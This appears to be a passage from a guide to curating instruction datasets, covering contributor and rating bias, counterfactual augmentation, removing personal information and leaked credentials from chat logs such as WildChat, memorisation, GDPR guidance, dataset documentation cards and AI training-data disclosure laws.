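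The Aya project asked everyone for these details at registration, so its figures are more reliable. Singh and colleagues reported that 68.1% of users identified as male and 28.5% as female, and that more than two thirds were between 18 and 35. These percentages don't show how many examples each group wrote. In 12 of the 65 languages, five or fewer people wrote all the examples, and a single volunteer wrote all those in Zulu. The team warned that the French examples might cover the food and history of France in detail but include little about French speakers in Togo or Québec.

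There is better evidence about how contributors' backgrounds affect their ratings than about how they affect their writing. In the experiment by Ali and colleagues, men rated the same responses as 18% less toxic and 20.9% less stereotyped than women did. Models fine-tuned on women's ratings did 3.4 percentage points better on toxicity than models fine-tuned on men's. The difference is modest, and the prompts were chosen to be about gender, where men and women seem especially likely to disagree. People within each group also disagreed a great deal.

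How the team combined the ratings mattered more. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote. Curators who have individual ratings should therefore keep them, since a majority vote discards the views of any group that makes up a small share of the raters.

### Changing the data

#### Rebalancing

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 gendered mentions of programmers, of which 720 are male. To balance them, a curator can delete 440 male mentions or add 440 female ones. Deleting mentions removes useful records, and adding them requires new text that may contain its own stereotypes.

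There is little evidence that rebalancing instruction data changes a model, because neither OLMo study tested it. The closest experiment filtered Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset to remove requests containing identity terms, which had mixed effects on refusals.

#### Swapping the group

A more systematic way to add text is to create paired examples. A program copies each record and swaps the gendered words, so that "The engineer checked his drawings" is paired with "The engineer checked her drawings". The curator can train on both versions, or swap the words in a random half of the records without copying them, which keeps the dataset the same size. Simple swapping produces some nonsense, such as a pregnant man or a female Abraham Lincoln, and it is much harder in languages where adjectives and articles also have to change.

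*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five small models, the newest of which was a version of Llama with about a billion parameters. Plain swapping reduced measured bias but made the models worse at predicting ordinary language. The team then had a larger model rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, and discarded the rewrites that were most ambiguous to the small model. This reduced bias without making the models worse at prediction. The result shows that paired data can change a model, but because the training text came from news commentary, it doesn't show how well the approach works for instruction data.

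Later training can undo the benefit. Demir and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 conversations that mentioned no people, then used reinforcement learning to make it more helpful. This worked, but the model also began to treat people differently by race and gender. One cause was the reward model, which gave identical responses higher scores when the request mentioned a white person or a man.

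To counter this, the team trained on pairs of requests that differed only in race or gender. In their most successful method, x is a request that mentions a woman, x′ is the same request about a man, y and y′ are the model's responses, r is the reward score, and τ swaps the gendered words in a response. Training reduces

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])²

where E is the average over many responses. The first half asks whether responses written for the man would score as well as those written for the woman if they were reworded to be about her, and the second half asks the reverse. Because each comparison uses the same request, the reward model's general preference for one group cancels out. The method slowed the growth of bias and kept most of the gain in helpfulness, but did not prevent bias from growing. A curator can supply paired requests for this kind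 of training, but balanced data alone won't keep a model even-handed.

#### Recruiting other contributors

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some developers deliberately recruit under-represented groups, but this is difficult to do well. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a preference dataset that sought feedback from many kinds of people and recorded their backgrounds, yet its sample was still disproportionately White, Western and educated.

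Diverse annotators also need varied responses to choose from. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that they differed widely in the values they preferred in responses. The 21 language models it tested gave much more uniform responses in English. When a model wrote four responses separately, on average only 15% of the sets included one that reflected traditional values, such as religious belief. When the researchers asked for four responses with diverse values at once, the figure rose to 60%.

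Four common methods of adapting a model worked poorly for teaching it traditional values from PRISM's responses, but all four worked substantially better with the more varied responses. The team used the same approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. The experiment concerned broad values, so it doesn't show that such data reduces stereotypes about women or ethnic minorities.

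### Choosing a target

All of these corrections need a target, and the choice of target can determine whether a group appears overrepresented or underrepresented. Suppose 90% of mechanics in a country are men, but only 75% of the mechanics in a dataset are. The dataset's share of men is 25 percentage points too high if the target is equal shares of men and women, but 15 points too low if the target is the country's workforce.

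Equal shares are easy to calculate and do not repeat past discrimination, but they do not match the makeup of many occupations. Real-world shares are accurate only for one country at one time, and a model that reproduces them may discourage people from entering jobs where their group is rare. Gadhia and colleagues used US labour statistics as a reference point and said that models need not match them. Official figures also leave some people out. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025), an audit of fictional workers written by language models, covered only two genders and four racial or ethnic groups because the US statistics lacked comparable data for others.

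Leaving groups out of a dataset avoids having to choose their proportions. Demir and colleagues trained a model on conversations that mentioned no people. It treated groups alike at first, but it was unhelpful, perhaps because it had seen so few examples, and the bias appeared later anyway. Some requests also depend on the person's group, such as a question about pregnancy, so the team labelled each pair of requests by whether the group should affect the answer. They acknowledged that these labels are contestable moral judgements.

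A single target for a whole dataset is probably a mistake. When a person's group has no bearing on a request, the advice should be equally good for everyone. Descriptions of a real workforce should use its actual figures, and medical answers should keep whatever details about sex or ancestry they need. Curators have the most choice with invented characters. Roughly equal shares are a reasonable default there, provided the curator also checks which jobs the women and men have.

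## Finding and removing personal information and secrets

People often paste whole documents into a chatbot without removing the names. A teacher who wants help with a recommendation letter may include the student's name and marks, a patient may describe an illness, and a programmer with a bug to fix may include a working password. If the chatbot's operator later publishes the conversations, these details end up in an instruction dataset.

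Some details, such as a full name or a phone number, identify a person directly, while others do so only in combination. Gender, date of birth and postal code together single out between 63% and 87% of Americans, according to estimates cited by Sun, Zemour and colleagues (2023) in *Does fine-tuning GPT-3 with the OpenAI API leak personally-identifiable information?* A program that removes only names and phone numbers can therefore leave people identifiable.

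### What WildChat's users agreed to

WildChat has one of the clearest consent procedures of any public chat log. Zhao and colleagues put two free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on Hugging Face and required no account. Every visitor first had to accept an agreement that let the team collect messages, responses and technical details about the visitor's device and connection. The agreement also let the team use this data for research and product development, publish it or share it with third parties, and keep it as long as necessary. A pop-up then asked the visitor to confirm that the data could be published or shared.

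Visitors could consent only for themselves. If a woman pastes in a message from her brother about his divorce, she has agreed to publish it without his consent, and he will probably never find out. The same problem arises when teachers paste in details about their students, or managers about their staff. A consent screen can't solve this, so the publisher has to find and remove other people's details.

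Before release, the WildChat team used software to remove names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web addresses. The paper lists ten languages for this step, but the dataset contains 68. The team also replaced each visitor's IP address, which identifies an internet connection, with a hash (a code calculated from the address). They published the hash with the visitor's country, state and browser details.

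The same IP address always produces the same hash, so anyone can group conversations that probably came from one person. *WildVis* (2024) describes a public search tool that groups conversations this way when a user clicks a hashed address. To study how people's use of chatbots changes over time, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) linked 2.5 million WildChat conversations to 1.8 million hashed addresses, after excluding those that looked like shared networks. Linking conversations makes people easier to identify, because someone may mention an employer in one and an illness in another.

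Zhao and colleagues acknowledged that researchers could link conversations in WildChat, but they also wrote that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual, which is too strong a claim. *PromptPrint* (2026), a study of whether people's prompting style identifies them, goes further and treats the hashing of IP addresses as a guarantee that WildChat contains no personal information. Hashing an IP address does not remove names from the messages themselves. Publishers who don't need to link conversations can leave the hashes out.

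### How much personal information remained

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, checked what was left in WildChat after the removal step. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking at most one from each hashed address so that a few heavy users would not dominate. They excluded very short conversations and those that opened with the same words as another. They searched the text for personal information with a commercial detector from Microsoft Azure, and used GPT-4 to label each conversation's task and any sensitive topics. In hand checks, GPT-4's labels were right about 89% of the time for tasks and 87% for topics.

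The detector found personal information in more than 70% of the users' queries. The rate for translation requests was lower, at 48%, but still worrying because people tend to translate real letters and documents. Almost 15% of the queries touched on sensitive topics that such detectors don't look for, such as sexual preferences or drug use. For example, a detector doesn't flag a question about how much cannabis to put in a drink, because the question contains no name or number. The person who asked might still be embarrassed if a colleague traced it to them.

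The 70% figure overstates how often people disclosed something real. Most of the detections were names of people or organisations, and an organisation's name is not usually personal information. Many of the people were probably fictional, since story writing is the most common task in WildChat as a whole and a detector flags characters' names as well as real people's. The detector also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. Mireshghallah and colleagues dropped the categories with the most errors, including passport numbers, although one of the passport numbers it flagged was real.

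Detection was much more reliable for the rarer categories. Nearly all the detected email addresses, street addresses and IP addresses were correct, and many belonged to real people. Some names in stories may also be real, since a user can write erotic fiction about a classmate. Neither software nor a human reader can always tell. The study doesn't estimate what share of conversations identify a real person. A curator could estimate this for a new dataset by checking a few hundred randomly chosen detections by hand.

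### Detection methods

There are three main ways to find identifiers in text:

- **Patterns** describe the format of an identifier, such as the @ sign and domain in an email address. They are fast and work well on anything with a fixed format, but not on names.
- **Named-entity models** are small language models trained to mark names of people, places and organisations, using the surrounding words as clues.
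- **Large language models** receive a list of categories and return the matching passages. They take more context into account but cost more to run.

Microsoft's Presidio, the open-source tool used on WildChat, combines pattern matching with a named-entity model. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) compared it with large language models given a simple prompt, using 1,000 online tutoring sessions. Precision and recall are defined as they are for toxicity filters, except that the items counted are passages of personal information.

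| Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, standard model | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Presidio, transformer model | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.91 | 0.73 |

The language models were far more precise, but no tool found more than 78% of the personal information. Presidio's biggest problem was numbers. It wrongly flagged 3,386 passages as dates. Gemini made this mistake only 16 times when its prompt also identified which messages were about maths. The tutoring company's own Presidio system had replaced part of a long decimal with a label for a US driving licence. Such errors can turn a correct worked solution in an instruction dataset into nonsense.

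Presidio also missed names that people typed casually. It recognised "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia", and "Hi Alex" only when a comma followed. Chatbot users often write like this. *DialogPII* (2026) notes that most research on removing identifiers has focused on medical documents, and that its methods don't transfer easily to conversation.

Even these recall figures may be too high. Zhou and colleagues had no access to the original transcripts, because the company had already removed the identifiers its system found. They used a language model to look for any that remained, and people checked samples of its output. If both the company's system and the language model missed a name, it was not in the answer key, so failing to detect it did not lower any tool's measured recall.

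A sensible procedure is to use patterns for anything with a fixed format and a language model for the rest, then have people review a sample. Sending raw chat logs to a commercial model discloses them to another company, so it's better to run an open-weight model locally. Yan and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to check ShareChat for identifiers that remained after removal. A newer detector, described in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), comes with a warning that it can miss identifiers and should be only one part of a larger system.

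### Estimating what the detectors miss

Suppose that 10,000 conversations in a dataset each contain one real identifier. A detector with 95% recall finds 9,500 and leaves 500. If a second detector catches 80% of those 500, then 100 remain. In general, the number left is

N · (1 − r₁) · (1 − r₂)

where N is the number of identifiers, r₁ is the recall of the first detector, and r₂ is the share of the remaining identifiers that the second one catches. A common mistake is to use the second detector's published recall for r₂. If both detectors struggle with names in lower case, the second may catch only half of what the first missed, and 250 identifiers remain instead of 100.

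Recall of 95% is also optimistic. At the 76% that Gemini 3 Pro achieved on the tutoring sessions, a single pass would leave 2,400.

Conversations with several identifiers are harder to clean completely. If each of the 10,000 conversations contained five identifiers, and the detector caught each one independently with 95% probability, it would fully clean only about 77% of the conversations (0.95⁵). About 2,260 would still contain at least one identifier.

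Reading a random sample of the cleaned data gives a better estimate of how many conversations still contain identifiers than multiplying published recall rates. If a reviewer reads n conversations and finds no identifiers, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Finding none in 300 conversations therefore shows only that fewer than about 1% are affected, which could still be 10,000 conversations in a dataset of a million.

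### Deletion, masking and substitution

After finding an identifier, a curator can delete it, mask it or replace it with an invented one. Deletion is the simplest, but it can leave a sentence that makes no sense. Masking replaces the identifier with a label, such as "[NAME]", that shows what type of information was removed. A model fine-tuned on many masked responses may learn to write "[NAME]" to users, so masking suits requests better than responses.

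Replacing personal details with plausible invented ones keeps the text natural and helps hide any real details the curator misses. If the curator masks 95 names out of 100, the other five are obviously real, whereas a reader can't easily pick them out among 95 invented names. The curator has to use the same substitute for each name throughout a conversation, in both the requests and the responses, or the dialogue stops making sense. Invented phone numbers should come from ranges reserved for fiction, since a random one may belong to somebody. The dataset's description should mention the substitution, so that nobody takes an invented person for a real one.

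The best way to handle personal information depends on its type. *CompanionBench* (2026), a test of AI companions based on real conversations, removed phone numbers, email addresses and social media accounts. It replaced dates with relative ones, such as "three days ago", and exact ages with age bands. These replacements keep the information a model needs to answer well. For example, a chatbot giving health advice may need to know that someone is in their sixties, but not their birthday.

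Sometimes a conversation identifies a person even after every name is removed. A detailed account of a dispute at a small school, for example, can point to one teacher. Deleting the whole conversation is safest in such cases.

#### What cleaned text still reveals

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) tested how much a language model could infer about users from cleaned chat logs. The researchers removed every explicit statement users made about their own demographics, then ran a filter for names. An open-weight model could still infer users' country with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.86, and their gender with 0.76. It often needed only the first 5% of a user's messages.

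The result shows that cleaned logs are not strictly anonymous, especially if a hash links all of one person's conversations. But knowing someone's country and gender is far from knowing who they are, so cleaning may still be useful. The researchers recommended controlled access and agreements that forbid users from re-identifying people.

### Passwords and keys

Programmers who ask a chatbot for help with code sometimes leave credentials (passwords, keys and tokens that let a program log in to a service) in the code. Mireshghallah and colleagues found some by accident when the Azure detector labelled several strings as international bank account numbers. None were account numbers, but most were access tokens for services such as Telegram.

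In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey (2026) reported that Truffle Security, a company that sells secret scanning, had scanned every public dataset on Hugging Face, 187 million files in all. The company's software looks for text in the format of a known credential, then checks with the service that issued it whether it still works. It found 221,303 different working credentials in 6,003 datasets, including 8,557 keys to Google cloud projects and 8,594 database logins.

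Truffle Security gains customers if the problem looks serious, but the count is hard to inflate because a credential either works or doesn't. The harm the credentials could do is less clear. Many of the databases had names that suggested tutorials or hobby projects, and the median size of those running on MongoDB, a popular database program, was just 2.8 megabytes. But the company said one credential gave access to personal information on an estimated 3.7% of the world's population. The scan covered every kind of dataset, including huge collections of code, and Ayrey doesn't give a separate figure for instruction data.

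In one of the examples, which came from a chat log, someone pasted code containing a key to a Brazilian lending company's Amazon cloud account into a chatbot. LMSYS-Chat-1M included the conversation, and other people spread the key about 18 times by copying the dataset. The key still worked when Truffle Security tested it.

Deleting a credential from a dataset doesn't stop it from working. Only the owner or the issuing service can revoke it, and often neither does. When Truffle Security retested 10,616 leaked Amazon keys in August 2026, 88% still worked, and the working keys had a median age of five years (*768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights*). A curator who finds a credential should delete it and report it to the owner or the service. Testing it is unwise, because logging in with someone else's key may break computer misuse laws.

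Pattern-based scanners miss credentials with unfamiliar formats. GitHub blocks programmers from publishing credentials it recognises, but 51.8% of the working credentials in a large collection of public code had a format the block doesn't cover, according to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). Curators can also search for long random-looking strings next to words such as "password" or "token".

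### What fine-tuned models reveal

A model can memorise its training examples and repeat parts of them to people who never saw the dataset. If the dataset is public, this adds little risk, because anyone looking for the information can already find it there. Memorisation matters more if the publisher has since withdrawn the data or restricted access to it, or if the model might show a stranger's details to ordinary users who weren't looking for them.

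An early test used emails from the energy company Enron, which a US regulator had made public. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned a version of GPT-3 to sort the emails into folders, then prompted it 1,800 times and recovered 256 identifiers from the training data, about 4% of the total. They defined identifiers broadly, including organisations, sums of money and other numbers, and only 51 of those recovered were people's names. In a second experiment, they trained the model on 149 emails to write the body of a message from its subject line, and recovered more than a quarter of the identifiers. Some of these may have come from GPT-3's original training, because the emails had been online for years and the team didn't subtract what the model could already produce before fine-tuning.

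The rates in newer work are lower, though the measure is stricter. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) fine-tuned several open-weight models on about 5,000 maths or coding examples for three passes. They recovered 2.38% of the training questions almost word for word from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.90% from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, or roughly 100 questions each. These models learned to predict the questions as well as the answers. Developers usually train only on the answers, which probably makes the questions harder to recover.

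A model is more likely to reproduce a training example that is repeated, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) calls repetition one of the strongest factors. In *FictionalQA* (2025), models trained on invented documents began to reproduce them word for word within a few passes, but reproduced almost nothing from similar documents outside the training data. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model had memorised its training set almost perfectly after 16 passes, whether the set had 200 examples or 3,200. The same experiments showed that repetition can improve reasoning, which gives developers a reason to repeat data despite the risk.

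Later training doesn't reliably remove what a model has memorised. The survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which examples memorised during fine-tuning often stayed memorised after training on human preferences. The study found little sign that models memorised the data used to train the reward model. A developer who must use sensitive text can lower the risk by removing duplicates and training on it for fewer passes, but removing identifiers before training is much more dependable.

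### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies whenever an organisation collects, stores, publishes or otherwise handles personal data, including data that identifies someone only indirectly. It can also apply to organisations outside the EU that offer a service to people there. The WildChat team worked in North America, but 3.58% of WildChat's users were in Germany and 3.42% in France, so GDPR may well cover the project.

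The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the "controller" and has most of the duties. It must have a legal basis, limit the data to what it needs, and tell people what it is doing.

The most detailed guidance on AI training data is *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. The EDPB adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and took comments until 30 October, so the final text may differ.

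#### What the draft asks of a downloader

According to the draft, a company that trains on a dataset someone else has scraped is normally a controller. It can't assume that the scraper has taken care of legal compliance, and the scraper is not normally responsible for what the company does with the data. This would apply, for example, to a company that wants to fine-tune a chatbot on ShareGPT conversations scraped by someone else.

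The company needs a legal basis. Consent is unlikely to work, since the company has no contact with the people in the data, and putting something online doesn't amount to consent. Most companies rely on "legitimate interest" instead, which has three conditions. The company's interest must be lawful, specific and real, the personal data must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

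Necessity may be the hardest condition to meet for instruction data. The EDPB asks whether a less intrusive method would work equally well and mentions synthetic data as an option. Developers already have large synthetic datasets, so the company would have to explain what the real conversations add. A good answer might be that models write much tidier requests than people do.

When weighing the interests, the EDPB relies heavily on what people could reasonably expect. Someone who posts a conversation on an open website that warns of scraping can expect companies to reuse it. A sister or colleague mentioned in the chat has no such expectation, so the company's case is stronger if it has removed third parties' details. The draft recommends filtering for data with a fixed format, replacing identifiers with placeholders, and removing duplicates to limit memorisation.

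The company also has to inform the people whose data it uses. If contacting everyone is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, it can instead publish a notice that describes the data and its sources, preferably with a link to whoever scraped it. A notice isn't enough in one EDPB example, where a developer fine-tunes a model on recent discussions among 5,000 people and has their names and email addresses. That developer should write to each of them.

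Data about health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation has stronger protection. Using it is forbidden unless a specific exception applies, and chat logs contain plenty of it. The EDPB suggests that a 2019 court ruling about search engines could help developers who collect such data unintentionally, if they try to keep it out, delete it when they find it and stop the model from revealing it. Someone using WildChat would have difficulty making this argument, because *Trust No Bot* documented the dataset's medical and sexual content in 2024.

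According to Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), the draft acknowledges that developers may not know what they have collected and can't easily make a model forget it, but doesn't always adjust its requirements to match. This criticism seems fair for the largest web scrapes, but it is weaker for instruction datasets, which are often small enough for a developer to search thoroughly before training.

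#### What the draft leaves out

Many of the people who publish instruction datasets are outside the draft's scope.

| Situation | Does the draft cover it? |
|---|---|
| A company scrapes shared chats to train its own model | Yes |
| A company trains on chats that someone else scraped | Yes |
| Someone scrapes chats and publishes them for others, without training a model | No |
| A chatbot's operator publishes its own users' conversations | No |
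| A public university scrapes chats for a research model | No |
| A company trains on WildChat, whose publisher collected the chats directly from users | Unclear |

The GDPR still applies in all these cases, as the EDPB points out, but publishers have to work out its requirements from the general rules. For example, an operator that relies on its users' consent must let them withdraw it, but acting on a withdrawal is difficult once others have copied the dataset. Users' consent also does not cover third parties' data, so the operator needs another legal basis for using that data.

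Other guidance covers some of these gaps. In April 2026 the EDPB published a separate draft on scientific research, which covers academic, public-sector and commercial projects and the reuse of personal data (Inside Privacy's *Guidelines 1/2026* (2026)). France's regulator, CNIL, allows the reuse of online databases in many cases, if nobody collected the data unlawfully and the new use fits the original purpose (CNIL's *AI and GDPR*). A downloader should therefore look into how the publisher obtained the conversations and record the answer.

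The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but that is a high standard. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, noted that the same data can be anonymous for one organisation but not for another. A student might be unable to identify anyone from WildChat's hashed IP addresses, but an internet provider that could calculate the same hashes from its own records might identify a customer.

The definition of personal data could also change. The European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. That proposal has been dropped, but the legal scholar Douwe Korff warned in October 2026 that attempts to revive it continue (Lawgent's *Douwe Korff om träningsdata till AI och EU-rätten* (2026)). A narrower definition might take some hashed or masked datasets outside the GDPR, but the GDPR would still cover a conversation that contains somebody's name and address.

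## Documenting a dataset and meeting disclosure laws

Licence tracing, toxicity screening and the removal of names all produce information that later users cannot see in the data file, such as which model wrote the responses or what a filter removed. Researchers have proposed several formats for recording this information, and the European Union and California now require model developers to publish some of it.

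### Documentation formats

The best-known format is the datasheet, proposed by Timnit Gebru and colleagues, in which a dataset's creators answer a long list of questions in prose. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements for language data, with more attention to whose language it is. Data cards, from Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google, are shorter summaries for readers with different levels of expertise.

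| Format | What it records | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Motivation, composition, collection, processing, uses, distribution, maintenance | Someone deciding whether to use one dataset |
| Data statement | Reasons for selecting the text, language variety, who spoke or wrote it, who annotated it | Someone checking whom the dataset represents |
| Data card | Key facts first, with more detail underneath | Mixed teams of managers, lawyers and engineers |
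| Hugging Face dataset card | A header with licence, language and size, then free text | Anyone browsing the site, and its search filters |
| Data Provenance Card | Licences, sources, creators, languages and tasks for many datasets, with links | Developers of mixtures |
| Croissant | Files, fields and licence, in code | Software that finds and loads datasets |
| SPDX 3.0 | Components, the relationships between them, and their licences, in code | Software that checks licences |

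Croissant comes from the industry group MLCommons, and Hugging Face generates Croissant files automatically for many of the datasets it hosts. SPDX began as a standard for listing the components of a program. Version 3.0 added datasets, and it can record both the licence a creator declared and the one a reviewer concluded applies. The two often differ, so recording both helps anyone tracing licences.

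Neither format makes the information more accurate. Jewitt and colleagues point out that such standards assume that licence information exists and is reliable. If an uploader chose the wrong licence on Hugging Face, the Croissant file will contain the same wrong licence, and software will act on it without checking it.

For a small team with one dataset to publish, the Hugging Face card is probably the best choice. Software can read its header, and the free text has room for a datasheet's answers.

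### Documenting a mixture

Documents written for a single dataset work poorly for mixtures. At five pages each, datasheets for the 450 datasets in Flan would fill 2,250 pages, and finding every dataset with a share-alike licence would mean reading all of them. Even a complete set of datasheets would leave out facts about the mixture, such as how many examples came from each dataset, which examples a filter removed, and how much the datasets overlap.

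The Data Provenance Card is a response to this problem, and Mahari and colleagues compare it to a bibliography. Each dataset has one structured record that links to its original documentation. To document a mixture, a developer selects the records for its datasets, and a program joins them into one file that the developer can sort and filter. Someone who later adds the mixture to a larger one can append their own records to the file without rewriting the existing ones.

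These cards still need fields for toxicity screening, personal information and known defects, which the standard record lacks. GPT-4 labelled each dataset's topics from a sample of 100 examples, so the topic lists are approximate. Links can break or lead to a page that has changed since the developer downloaded the data, so each record should include the exact version downloaded.

A complete list also helps the people who build a mixture. Xu and colleagues had to discard the first training run of the smaller Apertus 1.5 model, partly because the team had spread its data across personal folders and had no single list of what belonged in the mixture. The programs that launched the training found only some of the files and left out high-quality English web text, maths and code, and the model got worse at handling text. The team had also set the learning rate too high, so the missing data may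 not explain all of the damage. When an automatic clean-up later deleted some of the prepared data, the team could rebuild it because it had kept the preparation script for every dataset. This happened in pretraining, but a fine-tuning mixture can also lose a component without anyone noticing.

### An example card

Suppose a university group combines Dolly, OpenAssistant and Alpaca into a mixture of 77,013 examples. The three datasets are real, but the sample size for OpenAssistant, the screening results, the versions and the contact address in this card are fictional.

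| | Dolly | OpenAssistant | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Databricks' own repository, copied 3 November 2026 | The organisers' own repository, first release | Stanford's own repository, first release |
| Examples | 15,011 | 10,000 conversations, chosen at random | 52,002 |
| Who wrote the responses | Databricks employees | Volunteers, a few perhaps with AI tools | OpenAI's text-davinci-003 |
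| Licence | CC BY-SA 3.0 | Apache 2.0 | CC BY-NC 4.0 |
| Other terms | Copied Wikipedia passages are share-alike | None known | Stanford had accepted OpenAI's terms of use |
| Known defects | Uneven quality | Some harmful messages may remain; contributors were probably mostly men | Invented facts, stereotypes |

The rest of the card covers the mixture as a whole:

- Terms: non-commercial use only. Each part keeps its own licence, and a copy without Alpaca is available for commercial use.
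- Toxicity: Detoxify with a threshold of 0.5, after which a person reviewed every flagged example.
- Personal information: pattern matching and an open-weight model, with invented details in place of real ones. Reviewers then read 300 random examples and found a private person's name in two.
- Version: 1.2, 20 November 2026. Removed 41 duplicates from version 1.1.
- Contact: data@example.org, for corrections and removal requests.

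Omitting the separate licences would do the most harm. If the group labelled the whole mixture Apache 2.0, the label would be right only for the OpenAssistant part, and a company might train a product on the 52,002 examples from Alpaca, about two thirds of the total. Omitting the name of the model that generated the Alpaca examples would mislead a more careful company, which might get a commercial licence from Stanford without learning that OpenAI's terms were also relevant.

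A card that said only "screened for personal information" would be true but misleading, because many users would assume that no names remained. Two names in a sample of 300 examples suggest that about 500 remain in the mixture, though the sample is so small that the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 1,800.

Leaving dataset versions or a contact address out of the documentation causes problems later. Databricks has corrected Dolly since its release, so users who don't know which version a mixture contains can't tell whether it includes the corrections. Someone who finds their own name in an example needs an address to write to. Leaving out the average response length matters much less, because users can easily calculate it from the file.

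### Whether people complete and read documentation

Popular datasets have much more complete cards than obscure ones. In 2024 Xinyu Yang, Weixin Liang and James Zou published an analysis of 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had cards with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. But even in the popular datasets' cards, the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact, biases and limitations, made up only 2.1% of the text, while descriptions of the dataset and its structure made up about 70%.

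Documentation with every section filled in can still contain errors, and the licence audits found many in labels. Jewitt and colleagues cite a study by Pepe and colleagues that also found substantial gaps in the documentation of training data, biases and licences for models on Hugging Face.

There is less evidence on whether documentation changes what people do. In an experiment published in 2021, Karen Boyd asked 23 machine learning engineers to think aloud while solving a problem with a deliberately troubling dataset. The eleven who had a datasheet consulted it, and they mentioned ethical problems earlier and more often than the others. This is encouraging, but the study was small, and an engineer who notices a problem in front of a researcher may still use the data at work.

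Liang and colleagues ran a larger test, adding detailed model cards to 42 popular models that had short cards or none, and downloads rose moderately. That gives publishers a selfish reason to write documentation, but it doesn't show that anyone used the models more carefully. The licence audits suggest that many people aren't careful, since most developers dropped a dataset's copyright notice even when it was complete.

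### What the disclosure laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*. Providers must use a template from the Commission's AI Office. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that the summary must cover every stage of training, including fine-tuning and alignment. The summary's stated purposes include helping copyright holders and people whose personal data appears in the training material to exercise their rights.

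California's AB 2013 applies to developers of generative AI systems. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) describes the law as requiring a "high-level summary" of the training data in twelve categories, including how the developer acquired and cleaned the data.

| | EU summary | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones, and a general description of the rest | Sources or owners of the datasets |
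| Synthetic data | Whether the provider generated any, and with which models | Whether the developer used any |
| Personal information | No direct question, but the provider must disclose training on users' data | Whether the datasets include any |
| When it applies | Since 2 August 2025 for new models, and from 2 August 2027 for older ones | Since 1 January 2026, for systems released from 2022 onwards |
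| Enforcement | The Commission, since 2 August 2026 | No penalty in the law itself |

The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can also evaluate models and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's unfair competition law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation.

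The EU summary is a poor source of information about instruction datasets. Providers have to name only large public datasets, which the template defines as those that make up more than 3% of the public training data of their kind, such as text or images. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold is 300 billion tokens. Four million instruction examples of 1,000 tokens each total four billion tokens, or 0.04% of that text. The provider can therefore complete the form correctly without naming any of its instruction datasets.

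The question about synthetic data also seems to leave out a downloaded dataset that someone else generated with GPT-4, because it covers only text that the provider generated or commissioned.

The laws also differ on fine-tuning existing models. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a company that significantly modifies someone else's model has to report only the data used for that modification, so instruction datasets would easily pass the 3% threshold. But the Commission's guidelines generally require a report only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training, and ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. California's law expressly counts fine-tuning as a substantial modification if it materially changes the system's performance. A small company that fine-tunes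 an open model on Dolly and offers the chatbot to Californians therefore probably has to publish a disclosure under California's law but not under the EU's. Someone who only publishes a dataset has no duty under either law.

### How developers have complied

Most large developers were slow to comply with the EU rule. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) noted that OpenAI and Google had released GPT-5 and Gemini 3 with only very brief descriptions of their training data. ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* reported that in early 2026 only four providers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models.

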